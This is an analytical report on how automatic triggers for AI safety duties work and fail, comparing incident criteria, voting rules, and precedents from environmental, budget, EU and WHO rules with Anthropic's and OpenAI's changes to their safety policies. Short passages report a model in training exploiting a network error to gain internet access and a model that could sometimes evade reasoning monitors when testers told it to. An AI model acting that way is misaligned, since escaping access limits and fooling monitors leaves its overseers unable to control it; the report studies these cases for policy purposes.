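Some laws escalate obligations after an incident rather than a test, which avoids the problems of testing but brings others. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident calls for an international response and applies them to ten cases, nearly all real events from public records. The criteria include whether AI contributed to the incident, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders, and whether similar incidents had happened before. Three events lead to immediate escalation even if nobody has yet been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a model's weights; and a developer's loss of control.

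| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed hacking with AI; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; deliberate contamination of training data |
| Alert only (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed AI's role; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to report a dangerous user |

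The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. They worked less well for the deepfakes and the psychological harm, where each image or conversation did limited damage but the numbers were vast. Grok, a chatbot made by the AI company xAI, was producing about 6,700 of the images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases after grouping the individual events together, even though neither case reached the required severity in any single category of harm on the numerical scale. Someone applying the scale mechanically might therefore have dropped both.

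Gomez and colleagues trace under-detection to four causes, mainly by comparing their results with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

The first is a requirement to confirm harm before anyone has to report it. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft, but the harm may happen elsewhere. The World Health Organization's rules handle a similar problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

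Assessing each incident on its own is another cause. EU rules on digital failures require financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, but neither AI law has a working equivalent.

Some legal definitions are also impractical to test. A developer can't readily tell from its data whether its model has infringed "fundamental rights". SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, are clear but exclude most serious harm. The financial rules fall between the two, with thresholds such as a failure that affects 10% of a firm's users or lasts more than 24 hours.

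Finally, the laws are written for separate events, but some harms are continuous and don't begin on a particular day. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

This is useful evidence about how criteria fail, but not about how often. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to ten cases they chose, and they accept that other assessors might have judged some differently. There is no independent answer to which incidents deserved escalation, so the study gives no rate of false alarms or misses.

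### How accurate a reviewer has to be

Having a person review every result before a duty applies helps only if the reviewers are accurate enough, because they make mistakes too. The following example uses invented numbers to show how accurate they have to be.

Of 100 models, 10 are dangerous. A test flags 9 of the dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones. Each false alarm costs 1 and each miss costs 20. If the duty follows automatically from the flag, the total cost is

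9 × 1 + 1 × 20 = 29

Now suppose a reviewer examines the 18 flagged models first. The reviewer correctly clears 6 of the 9 false alarms but wrongly clears a share *f* of the 9 dangerous models. The total cost becomes

3 × 1 + 1 × 20 + 9*f* × 20 = 23 + 180*f*

This is less than 29 only if *f* is below 1 in 30. A reviewer who recognised two-thirds of the false alarms but wrongly cleared one dangerous model in 20 would make things worse, raising the total from 29 to 32.

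More generally, if the reviewer clears *r* false alarms costing F each, and the test has flagged *d* dangerous models whose misses cost M each, review pays when

*f* < *r*F / (*d*M)

The answer therefore depends heavily on what the duty is and how rare danger is. In each of these cases the reviewer still clears two-thirds of the false alarms:

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Dangerous models in 100 | Review pays if *f* is below |
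|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 1 in 30 (3%) |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 in 15 (13%) |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 11 in 30 (37%) |

The third row could describe a halt, which does more damage when imposed by mistake. In the last row, the test still flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, but dangerous models are so rare that more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. In that case, even a fairly careless reviewer can do some good.

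Nobody has measured *f* for AI regulators. In the GAO's 1991 review of troubled banks, regulators had been too lenient in 37 of 72 cases. If each of those cases counted as wrongly clearing a dangerous bank, *f* would be about a half, far above every limit in the table. The comparison may be unfair, since those regulators weren't deciding whether to lift a duty that already applied.

Delay can matter as much as error. Suppose each model is in use for a year, a dangerous one does its harm at a steady rate, and the duty waits for a two-week review. In the original example, the nine flagged dangerous models would cause about 7 in harm during the reviews, while clearing the six false alarms would save only 6. The review would therefore do more harm than good even if it never wrongly cleared a dangerous model. If the duty applied during the review, the loss from waiting would be only about 0.2,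 which favours reviewing the result after the duty begins.

Reviewing flagged models also doesn't catch the dangerous model that the test missed. It is one of 82 unflagged models, and finding it would save 20, more than three times what the reviewer saves by clearing false alarms. An official with one-way discretion could impose the duty on up to 19 safe models while looking for it and still achieve a net saving. But officials may not be able to find it without a better test.

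### Better measurements before more review

Repeating a test helps if its errors are random. Suppose the duty applies only when at least two of three runs flag a model, and each run is independently right 90% of the time. The test then misses 2.8% of dangerous models instead of 10%, and false alarms fall by the same proportion. But extra runs would not have settled how METR should score cheating or which harness ARC Prize should use, because errors in those choices affect every run alike.

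Combining different tests can help with them, provided that the tests have different weaknesses. A rule might impose the duty if either of two tests flags a model, or only if both do. If each is as accurate as the test in the example and their errors are independent, the costs for 100 models are

| Duty applies when | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 |
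|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags the model | 1 | 9 | 29 | 14 |
| Either of two tests does | 0.1 | 17.1 | 19.1 | 17.6 |
| Both of two tests do | 1.9 | 0.9 | 38.9 | 10.4 |
| Two of three runs do | 0.28 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 3.9 |

A single positive test is therefore enough when misses are very harmful. Otherwise, it is better to require both tests to be positive. This fits a law that requires outside evaluation after any one warning sign but halts a model only after several. The last row looks best mainly because it assumes that errors in the three runs are independent, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

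Lawmakers can also set the trigger below the level of concern, as Google does with its alert thresholds. If the level of concern is 40 hours and the human times could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, a trigger at 17 hours would leave room for that error. Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is, which is some reason to set the trigger lower rather than higher. Suppose the lower trigger catches all 10 dangerous models in the example but flags 20 safe ones. The cost then falls from 29 to 20, but if a miss costs only 5, it rises from 14 to 20.

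Anthropic made a similar tradeoff with the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5. It temporarily chose a wider margin against attempts to bypass them while it worked to make its filters flag fewer harmless requests.

Wider margins and more indicators can both cause *alarm fatigue*, in which people stop taking warnings seriously because so many are false. In the example, 63% of flags are false alarms under the either-of-two rule, compared with 50% under a single test. An automatic duty would still apply to each flagged model, but evaluators used to false alarms might do the required work badly, and companies would have a good argument for abolishing the rule.

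Gomez and colleagues found that some of their criteria are permanently satisfied, because the psychological harm from chatbots is continuous and worldwide. Escalation becomes meaningless if the criteria are always met, but ignoring them would hide a serious harm. Their solution comes from banks, which expect some losses from fraud and react when those losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI trigger would similarly respond to an unusual change in how common or severe a harm was. This requires agreed categories of harm, continuous data and a reliable baseline, but AI developers have so far published only occasional snapshots.

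The same approach might suit tests of capability, since METR's data seem to measure the rate of progress better than the level. A trigger could go off when progress ran well ahead of its trend, which would produce fewer alarms than a fixed level that every new model passes. But such a trigger would never go off if time horizons kept doubling every four months as expected, even though models could become dangerous along the way.

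## Do automatic triggers survive once they become costly?

An automatic trigger removes only the decision to escalate. Somebody still has to determine whether its conditions have been met, somebody defines what the test measures, and a legislature, council or company board can usually change the rule. When the heavier duty becomes expensive, people can use these decisions to try to avoid it.

In the invented three-tier agreement, a score of 80 or more halts a model. If a popular model scores 82, its supporters have four ways out:

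| Way out | In the invented agreement | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the finding | The laboratory doesn't enter the 82 in the register | Perhaps nobody |
| Redefine the measure | Member states drop some tasks from the test or raise the threshold to 90 | Specialists |
| Suspend the rule | Member states vote to ignore the halt for a year | Everyone |
| Repeal the rule | Member states delete the top tier | Everyone |

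In the earlier game, the developer bought safeguards only if it thought the chance of escalation was above 30%. If each of the four ways out independently frees the developer with probability *e*, the duty still applies with probability (1 − *e*)⁴, which is above 30% only if *e* is below about 26%. In practice the four aren't independent, because people who fail with one will try another.

### Waiting for a finding in St. Louis

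The US Clean Air Act has a clear automatic trigger. It sorts areas with too much ozone, the main ingredient of smog, into five classes from Marginal to Extreme, and gives each class a deadline for cleaning up. A Marginal, Moderate or Serious area that misses its deadline moves to a stricter class "by operation of law". In a Moderate area, a plant generally counts as a major source of pollution if it can emit 100 tons a year, and anyone who builds a new major source must cut emissions elsewhere by 1.15 tons for every ton it will add. In a Serious area, the figures are 50 tons and 1.2 tons.

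But an area moves only once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finds that it missed the deadline. The Act gives the agency six months to make that finding. St. Louis, a Moderate area, missed its deadline in November 1996, so the EPA had to make its finding by May 1997. It didn't, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued.

In 2001 a federal judge ordered the EPA to decide whether St. Louis had met the ozone standard. The agency published its finding in March but delayed its effect. In June it withdrew the finding and gave St. Louis until 2004, saying that some of the ozone had blown in from elsewhere. An appeals court struck down the extension in November 2002, and the EPA moved St. Louis to the Serious class in January 2003, more than five years late. By then the air had improved, and in May the agency declared that the area met the standard, ending the Serious classification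 after less than four months.

The Sierra Club had also asked the courts to backdate the move to 1997. In *Sierra Club v. Whitman* (2002), another appeals court refused, because the states would have faced penalties for not doing things nobody had yet told them to do. This was fair to the states, but it meant the delay had spared them years of stricter duties. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act avoid this problem by starting the duties when a model meets the condition. This approach is easier to justify for compute, because a developer can count its own operations.

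More recent delays have been shorter. In October 2022 the EPA ruled on a large group of areas about eight months late. The agency may also disregard ozone readings caused by exceptional events such as wildfires. This is sensible, but it gives a state just above the limit a strong reason to look for evidence that smoke raised its readings.

### Automatic cuts to the US budget

In 1985 Congress bound itself with an automatic trigger in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. Senator Warren Rudman, one of its sponsors, called the bill "a bad idea whose time has come". It set a limit on the federal deficit and lowered that limit every year until it reached zero in 1991. If officials projected a deficit well above the limit, automatic cuts would follow, half from defence and half from other programmes, with Social Security and some others exempt.

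The first problem was who would make the finding. Budget officials working for the president and for Congress would each estimate the deficit. The Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, would review their estimates and report the necessary cuts, and the president had to order exactly those cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the Comptroller General could not do this job, because Congress could remove him and the Constitution doesn't let Congress control an officer who carries out the laws. The Court found that he had to interpret the law and use his judgment about the facts, and so rejected the defenders' argument that his task was mechanical.

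The Act's fallback required Congress to vote on the cuts, which made the trigger discretionary. In 1987 Congress made it automatic again by giving the finding to the White House budget office. It raised the limits in the same law:

| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
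| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
| 1991 | 0 | $64 billion | $269 billion |

The cuts depended on the deficit that officials projected around the start of the year, not the actual deficit. An optimistic forecast could therefore avoid them, and the forecasters worked for a president who wanted to avoid them. Congress also moved a military payday by one day so that it fell in a different fiscal year. For 1990, the projected deficit required cuts of only $16 billion, most of which Congress later cancelled, and the actual deficit exceeded the limit by $121 billion.

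In the summer of 1990, projections showed automatic cuts of about $85 billion for the following year. Congress and President George H. W. Bush, who had promised not to raise taxes, agreed instead on tax increases and spending cuts worth nearly $500 billion over five years. They also replaced the fixed deficit limits with caps on annual spending and a requirement that new tax and benefit laws not add to the deficit.

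Gramm-Rudman therefore partly succeeded, in that the prospect of automatic cuts helped force a deal that neither party wanted. But the further the deficit rose above the limit, the larger the automatic cut became and the less anyone expected Congress to allow it. Such expectations can be wrong. In 2013, automatic cuts of about the same size under a later law did take effect when the parties failed to agree. Congress then softened them in a series of deals.

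### European governments judging each other

The EU expects its members to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP. A government that exceeds this limit can face a series of steps that end in a fine. At first, the Council, made up of the member states' finance ministers, had to vote for each step.

In November 2003 France and Germany both had deficits of around 4% of GDP. The Commission asked EU finance ministers to find that neither country had done enough to reduce its deficit, and to move both closer to a fine. Some of the ministers could expect to be in the same position one day. Too few ministers agreed to the request, and the Council instead declared the procedure "in abeyance".

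The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension because the rules gave the ministers no power to create one. But the court also held that the Commission couldn't challenge the ministers' failure to reach a majority for the next step, so the ministers could still stall the procedure by not voting for that step. In 2005 the governments made the rules more flexible.

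In 2011, after the euro area's debt crisis, the EU tried to close this way out by adopting *reverse voting*, under which a measure takes effect unless a vote stops it. If the Commission recommends fining a euro-area country, the fine now stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Suppose a qualified majority is 65 of 100 votes. A fine with 60 votes for and 40 against would fail under ordinary voting but stand under reverse voting. Abstaining now helps a fine stand, whereas under ordinary voting it helps block one.

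The first serious test came in 2016. Spain had run a deficit of 5.1% of GDP in 2015 against a target of 4.2%, and Portugal had run one of 4.4% against a target of 2.5%. In May the Commission postponed its decision until July, after Spain's June election. On July 12 the ministers found that neither government had taken effective action. The Commission then had 20 days to recommend a fine, which for Spain would have been about €2 billion.

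However, the 2011 rules also allowed the Commission to recommend a smaller fine, or none, if a government gave reasons, and both governments did. On July 27 the Commission recommended cancelling the fines, citing the difficult economy, the two countries' reforms and their promises to comply. The ministers let the recommendation stand. Reverse voting now favoured the two countries, because the ministers would have needed a qualified majority to overturn the cancellation.

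Reverse voting made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but it didn't make the Commission propose one. The Commission's reluctance was understandable, since a fine would have added to the deficit it was meant to punish. When the EU rewrote the rules in 2024, it had never fined a country for its deficit. It had fined Spain and Austria after regional authorities misreported their figures, which suggests that officials find it easier to punish a false report than a bad result. An AI law might likewise have more success with penalties for faked test scores than with halts.

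### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The first triggers were if-then commitments that AI companies wrote for themselves, so each company could repeal its own. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one without this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as a move from a "binary trigger" to more flexible responses.

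Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before then. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of changes that it once finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and that in October 2024 it extended the limit to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush. In May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and began applying that standard to its models the same month.

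The log also shows that Anthropic's models were close to one threshold. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold. GovAI explains that the policy kept only the higher threshold, two years of AI progress in a single year, and no longer committed Anthropic to making an affirmative case. In April, Anthropic specified that the higher threshold referred to progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

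The timing looks bad, but Anthropic published each of these changes. It also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had found that the model did not cross the threshold. Crossing it would have required such a report, among other things.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy besides competition from less careful rivals. The first was that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results made a weak case for action.

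Anthropic also complained that the US government had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety. It doubted that any company could provide the strictest safeguards alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

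Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company that can change a commitment at any time hasn't committed to anything, because the real condition for a pause was always whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea. The same critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards but not to remove the if-then structure, and wrote that people had chosen careers partly because of the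 promise.

Karnofsky answered that his writings had always treated voluntary commitments as a step towards regulation, and that a completely new kind of policy was bound to change dramatically. He also wanted more specific evidence of who had promised what. thezvi was less forgiving and wrote that Anthropic had already changed some requirements "when inconvenient".

The critics are right that a pledge is weak when the company that made it can withdraw it. Still, Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company is judging its own policy, but those filters exist and the new policy keeps them.

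On November 30, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The pause covers the general release of new advanced models, whereas the old pledge covered training, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

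Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. A short delay may therefore cost a company less than its managers fear, though one day's share price is weak evidence. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic chose to wait in November, although no rule required it to.

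### OpenAI and the word "halt"

OpenAI kept its written thresholds, but what they required was less clear. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, before the company uses the model internally on a large scale.

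The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do, and called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The text gives some support to both sides. Its table of thresholds mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but not in the column that lists the required safeguards. OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company settled the question in its own favour and published the clarification together with the model.

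The Critical level was a harder test. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached this level for hacking, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level.

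| What OpenAI had written in 2025 | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards and controls | Paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and continued some of the rest |
| Have safeguards during development that sufficiently reduce the risk | Isolated its training systems and monitored Astra's use of tools |
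| It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | It was still rewriting the framework on August 18 |

OpenAI also paused *reinforcement learning* (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models for two weeks. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 1 it formally designated Astra as Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later.

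Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on how one reads it. If "halt further development" means all development, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had specified the safeguards, and it never reported doing so. But the rule requires a halt only until the safeguards are specified, which is much easier than building them. OpenAI announced its new security requirements on the same day as its warning about Astra, so the halt could have ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI could also argue that "cannot rule out" is not a finding that a model has reached the level. By the time it made that finding, it had also decided that the safeguards were good enough.

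The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which is a stronger duty. But OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has met it, on the recommendation of an internal advisory group.

OpenAI did much of what the rule was meant to achieve. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

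The monitoring relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. An outside body might still have approved the release, but the written rule didn't require one to review it.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. She thought developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period.

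OpenAI's most complete known halt that autumn followed an incident rather than the crossing of a threshold. On September 20, a model in training exploited a network configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that every model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before it reaches customers.

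OpenAI therefore acted more forcefully on its own judgment after an incident than under its written rule for a test result. But a warning threshold is supposed to prompt action before anything has gone wrong, so being ready to stop after incidents is a poor substitute.

### What a breakable rule can still do

Defenders of automatic triggers can accept all of this and reply that a breakable rule still helps as long as breaking it is visible and costly, as in Lohmann's model of a commitment that can be overridden at a fixed cost.

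On this view, the less burdensome parts of a rule are likely to survive while the others are dropped. Anthropic roughly fits this pattern. It introduced its first set of stricter safeguards, which it considered a reasonable burden, but dropped its pledge to pause before ever having to honour it.

The EU's deficit limit also seems to have influenced governments that had little reason to fear a fine. In *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), the economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found that after the EU adopted the limit, more governments ran deficits close to 3%. Large deficits became less common, but so did surpluses. Governments may have worried about their reputations or about lenders. The limit also seems to have become a target, the same problem that arises when developers aim just below a threshold.

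The reply is weakest when someone withholds a finding, since outsiders can't punish a breach they don't know about. Monitors had recorded the ozone in St. Louis, so the public knew the city had missed its deadline, but a developer's test results may never leave the company.

Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they risk fines if they break it or mislead the public about their compliance. But they can change the framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summed up the law as requiring companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". A company that finds a duty too burdensome therefore has good reason to remove it openly instead of breaking it quietly. Outsiders would at least learn of the change, but the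 law would still let the company drop the duty.

GovAI also prefers an open repeal to a pledge that a company won't honour. Anthropic could have invoked the escape clause in its old policy, but that would have tempted it to argue that its model added little risk. However, GovAI worries that the public will react less strongly to a report that the risk is unacceptable than it would have to a pause under the old policy.

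### Rules that lasted

The Clean Air Act's ozone trigger has been in force since 1990, although the EPA has repeatedly applied it late. One reason it has survived may be that any citizen can sue the agency for missing a deadline. The St. Louis lawsuit took years, but without it the EPA might never have made the finding. Another reason may be that the EPA makes the finding but can't rewrite the statute, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can both make the findings under their own policies and rewrite those policies. Congress has also had less reason to step in because an area that moves up a class faces stricter permits but doesn't have to close its factories.

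This makes the Act a weak precedent for an automatic halt. It shows that a trigger for moderately expensive duties can last for decades. But Gramm-Rudman lasted only until it required very large cuts, and even the EU's fines, which were small compared with a national budget, proved too heavy to impose. In 2024 the EU reduced them to at most 0.05% of GDP for each six months that a government fails to act, presumably to make the Commission more willing to impose them.

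The budget rules that replaced Gramm-Rudman lasted until 2002, although Congress increasingly evaded them once the budget moved into surplus. They were easier to keep because they applied to the laws Congress passed, while the old limits had also depended on the state of the economy. An AI rule could similarly require a developer to finish certain security work before starting a large training run, because the developer controls whether it does that work but can't fully control how dangerous the resulting model will be.

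A rule may also last longer if it states in advance when it can be suspended. In 2003 the finance ministers made up their own exception for France and Germany, and the Court annulled it. By March 2020 the EU's rules contained a clause for severe downturns. The governments activated it when the pandemic struck, and it stayed in effect until the end of 2023. An AI agreement could include a similar clause for a halt that cut off hospitals. For instance, it could let the member states suspend the halt for 30 days by a public vote, after which the halt would resume unless they voted to extend the suspension.

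## Who can pull the trigger in an agreement between states?

France and Germany escaped the EU's deficit procedure in 2003 even though a commission monitored them and a court could overrule the ministers. Most agreements between states have no such commission or court, so the states that would bear a heavier duty help decide whether it applies.

In the invented three-tier agreement, the laboratory needs the model to produce a score, and usually only the developer's home government can force the developer to hand over the model. That government may also have a seat on the panel that reviews the score, and perhaps a veto. As a last resort, it can withdraw from the agreement. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was withdrawing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, days after expelling the inspectors.

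### Consensus, majority and reverse voting

Under consensus, a measure passes if no state objects. Under majority voting, it passes if enough states vote for it. Under reverse voting, as with the EU's deficit fines, it takes effect unless enough states vote against it.

Suppose ten states must decide whether a model's score calls for an outside evaluation, and six votes make a majority. When the evaluation is warranted, each state independently supports it with a probability of 40%, abstains with 30% and objects with 30%. When it is unwarranted, the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. These numbers are invented, but they give the three rules very different results:

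| Rule | What stops the evaluation | Goes ahead if warranted | Goes ahead if unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | One objection | 3% | 0.01% |
| Majority | Fewer than six votes in favour | 17% | 0.01% |
| Reverse voting | Six votes against | 95% | 37% |

Reverse voting does so well on warranted evaluations because abstentions no longer help the accused state, but it also lets through more than a third of the false alarms. The gap between the last two columns is about 59 points under reverse voting, 17 under majority voting and 3 under consensus. The developer in the earlier game needed a gap of more than 30 points, so only reverse voting would lead it to buy safeguards.

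Real states don't vote independently, though. Suppose the developer's home state has four allies that always object when it does. One more objection then stops the evaluation, and the chance that a warranted evaluation survives reverse voting falls from 95% to 17%. If stopping an evaluation took eight votes, the chance would be 84% even with the four allies. The number of votes needed to block matters as much as the direction of the vote.

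Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of another member's territory. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. This is about as strong as a trigger between states can be on paper, but no state is known to have demanded such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence and may face an inspection in return.

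A veto is harder to overcome than a bloc of allies. The UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to make a decision, and any of its five permanent members can block one. Most frontier AI developers are based in the United States or China, which are both permanent members. If a treaty left the Council to decide when to order a halt, either country could veto the order to protect its own companies.

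### Diseases that countries must always report

The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations use an automatic trigger for a light duty and a discretionary one for the next step up. A country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of establishing that it has even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or a new type of human influenza. Gomez and colleagues modelled their criteria for immediate escalation on this list.

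For anything else, including Ebola, national officials answer four questions. Is the impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? The country must notify if its own officials answer yes to at least two.

The list works well when reporting is a small burden. On April 1, 2024, the United States notified the WHO that a person in Texas had bird flu and inflamed eyes, and nobody had to decide whether one mild case was important.

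However, reporting can harm the state that does it. When South Africa reported the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries began banning flights from southern Africa within days. A government that expects such treatment has a reason not to look very hard for outbreaks. Reporting an AI incident could be worse, because a state that disclosed a theft of model weights might also reveal to a rival that its laboratories are poorly secured.

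A list also covers only dangers named in advance. On December 30, 2019, doctors in Wuhan shared a laboratory report that identified a patient's infection as SARS, which would have required immediate notification. The virus was in fact a close relative of SARS that was not on the list. On December 31, the WHO noticed public reports of the outbreak, and it asked China about it on January 1. The regulations give a country 24 hours to answer such a request. China replied on January 3.

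The WHO could at least ask a government about a suspected outbreak, because the International Health Regulations let it use information from doctors, journalists and other unofficial sources. Patients also travel, which makes an epidemic hard to hide for long. An AI incident may leave no trace outside the company where it happened, so an AI agreement that relied on governments' own reports would be easier to evade.

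### Declaring an emergency

The next step is a *public health emergency of international concern*. The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one after hearing from an expert committee and the affected country. Neither can veto the decision. The Director-General also decides when to convene the committee.

| Outbreak | First official report or WHO alert | Emergency declared | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
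| Ebola in West Africa | March 23, 2014 | August 8, 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola in the Congo | August 1, 2018 | July 17, 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | December 31, 2019 | January 30, 2020 | 30 |

In June 2014 the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières was already calling the Ebola outbreak out of control. WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency that month, according to emails the Associated Press obtained the following year, but they worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. One memo included a warning that a declaration could look like "a hostile act". The Director-General, Margaret Chan, didn't convene the committee until August, when more than 900 people had died. The committee unanimously advised her to declare an emergency. An independent panel later called the delay unjustifiable and suggested adding an intermediate level of alert.

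So an official whom no government could formally overrule still held back, much as national officials do. The WHO depends on its members for money and for access to outbreaks, so its head has a practical reason not to offend them. During the Congo outbreak, the committee advised against a declaration three times, partly because it feared that other countries would close their borders.

With COVID-19, the WHO convened the committee much sooner. It met on January 22 and 23, split almost evenly, and advised a declaration a week later, when there were nearly 8,000 confirmed cases. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have made the declaration at the first meeting. The panel was more critical of February, which it called a lost month. Many governments did little then because a declaration brings only recommendations, which countries are free to ignore. Declaring eight days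 earlier would have achieved little if governments had still waited.

The regulations have included a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", since September 2025. The Director-General also decides when to declare one. The United States rejected the change and has since left the WHO, which shows that a better trigger can do little about a state that won't take part.

### Bonds that paid by formula

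In 2017 the World Bank tried to remove the decision altogether. It sold $320 million of *pandemic bonds*, and arranged another $105 million of similar cover, to help poor countries pay for fighting epidemics. Investors received high interest, but if an outbreak met conditions written into the contract, they would lose some or all of their money and the poor countries would get it. An outside firm would check the conditions against the WHO's figures, so no official could withhold the payout.

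For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 of them in a second country. The Congo outbreak of 2018–2020 killed 2,287 people. But only a few of the victims died in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. (A separate fund, from which officials could release money at their discretion, paid out about $61 million.)

Spread to a second country is a poor measure of how much help the first country needs, though it makes some sense as a sign that an epidemic is getting out of control. The Congo is so large that an outbreak can travel a long way without crossing a border. The automatic trigger clearly failed here, because its formula could not take this into account as a panel could have.

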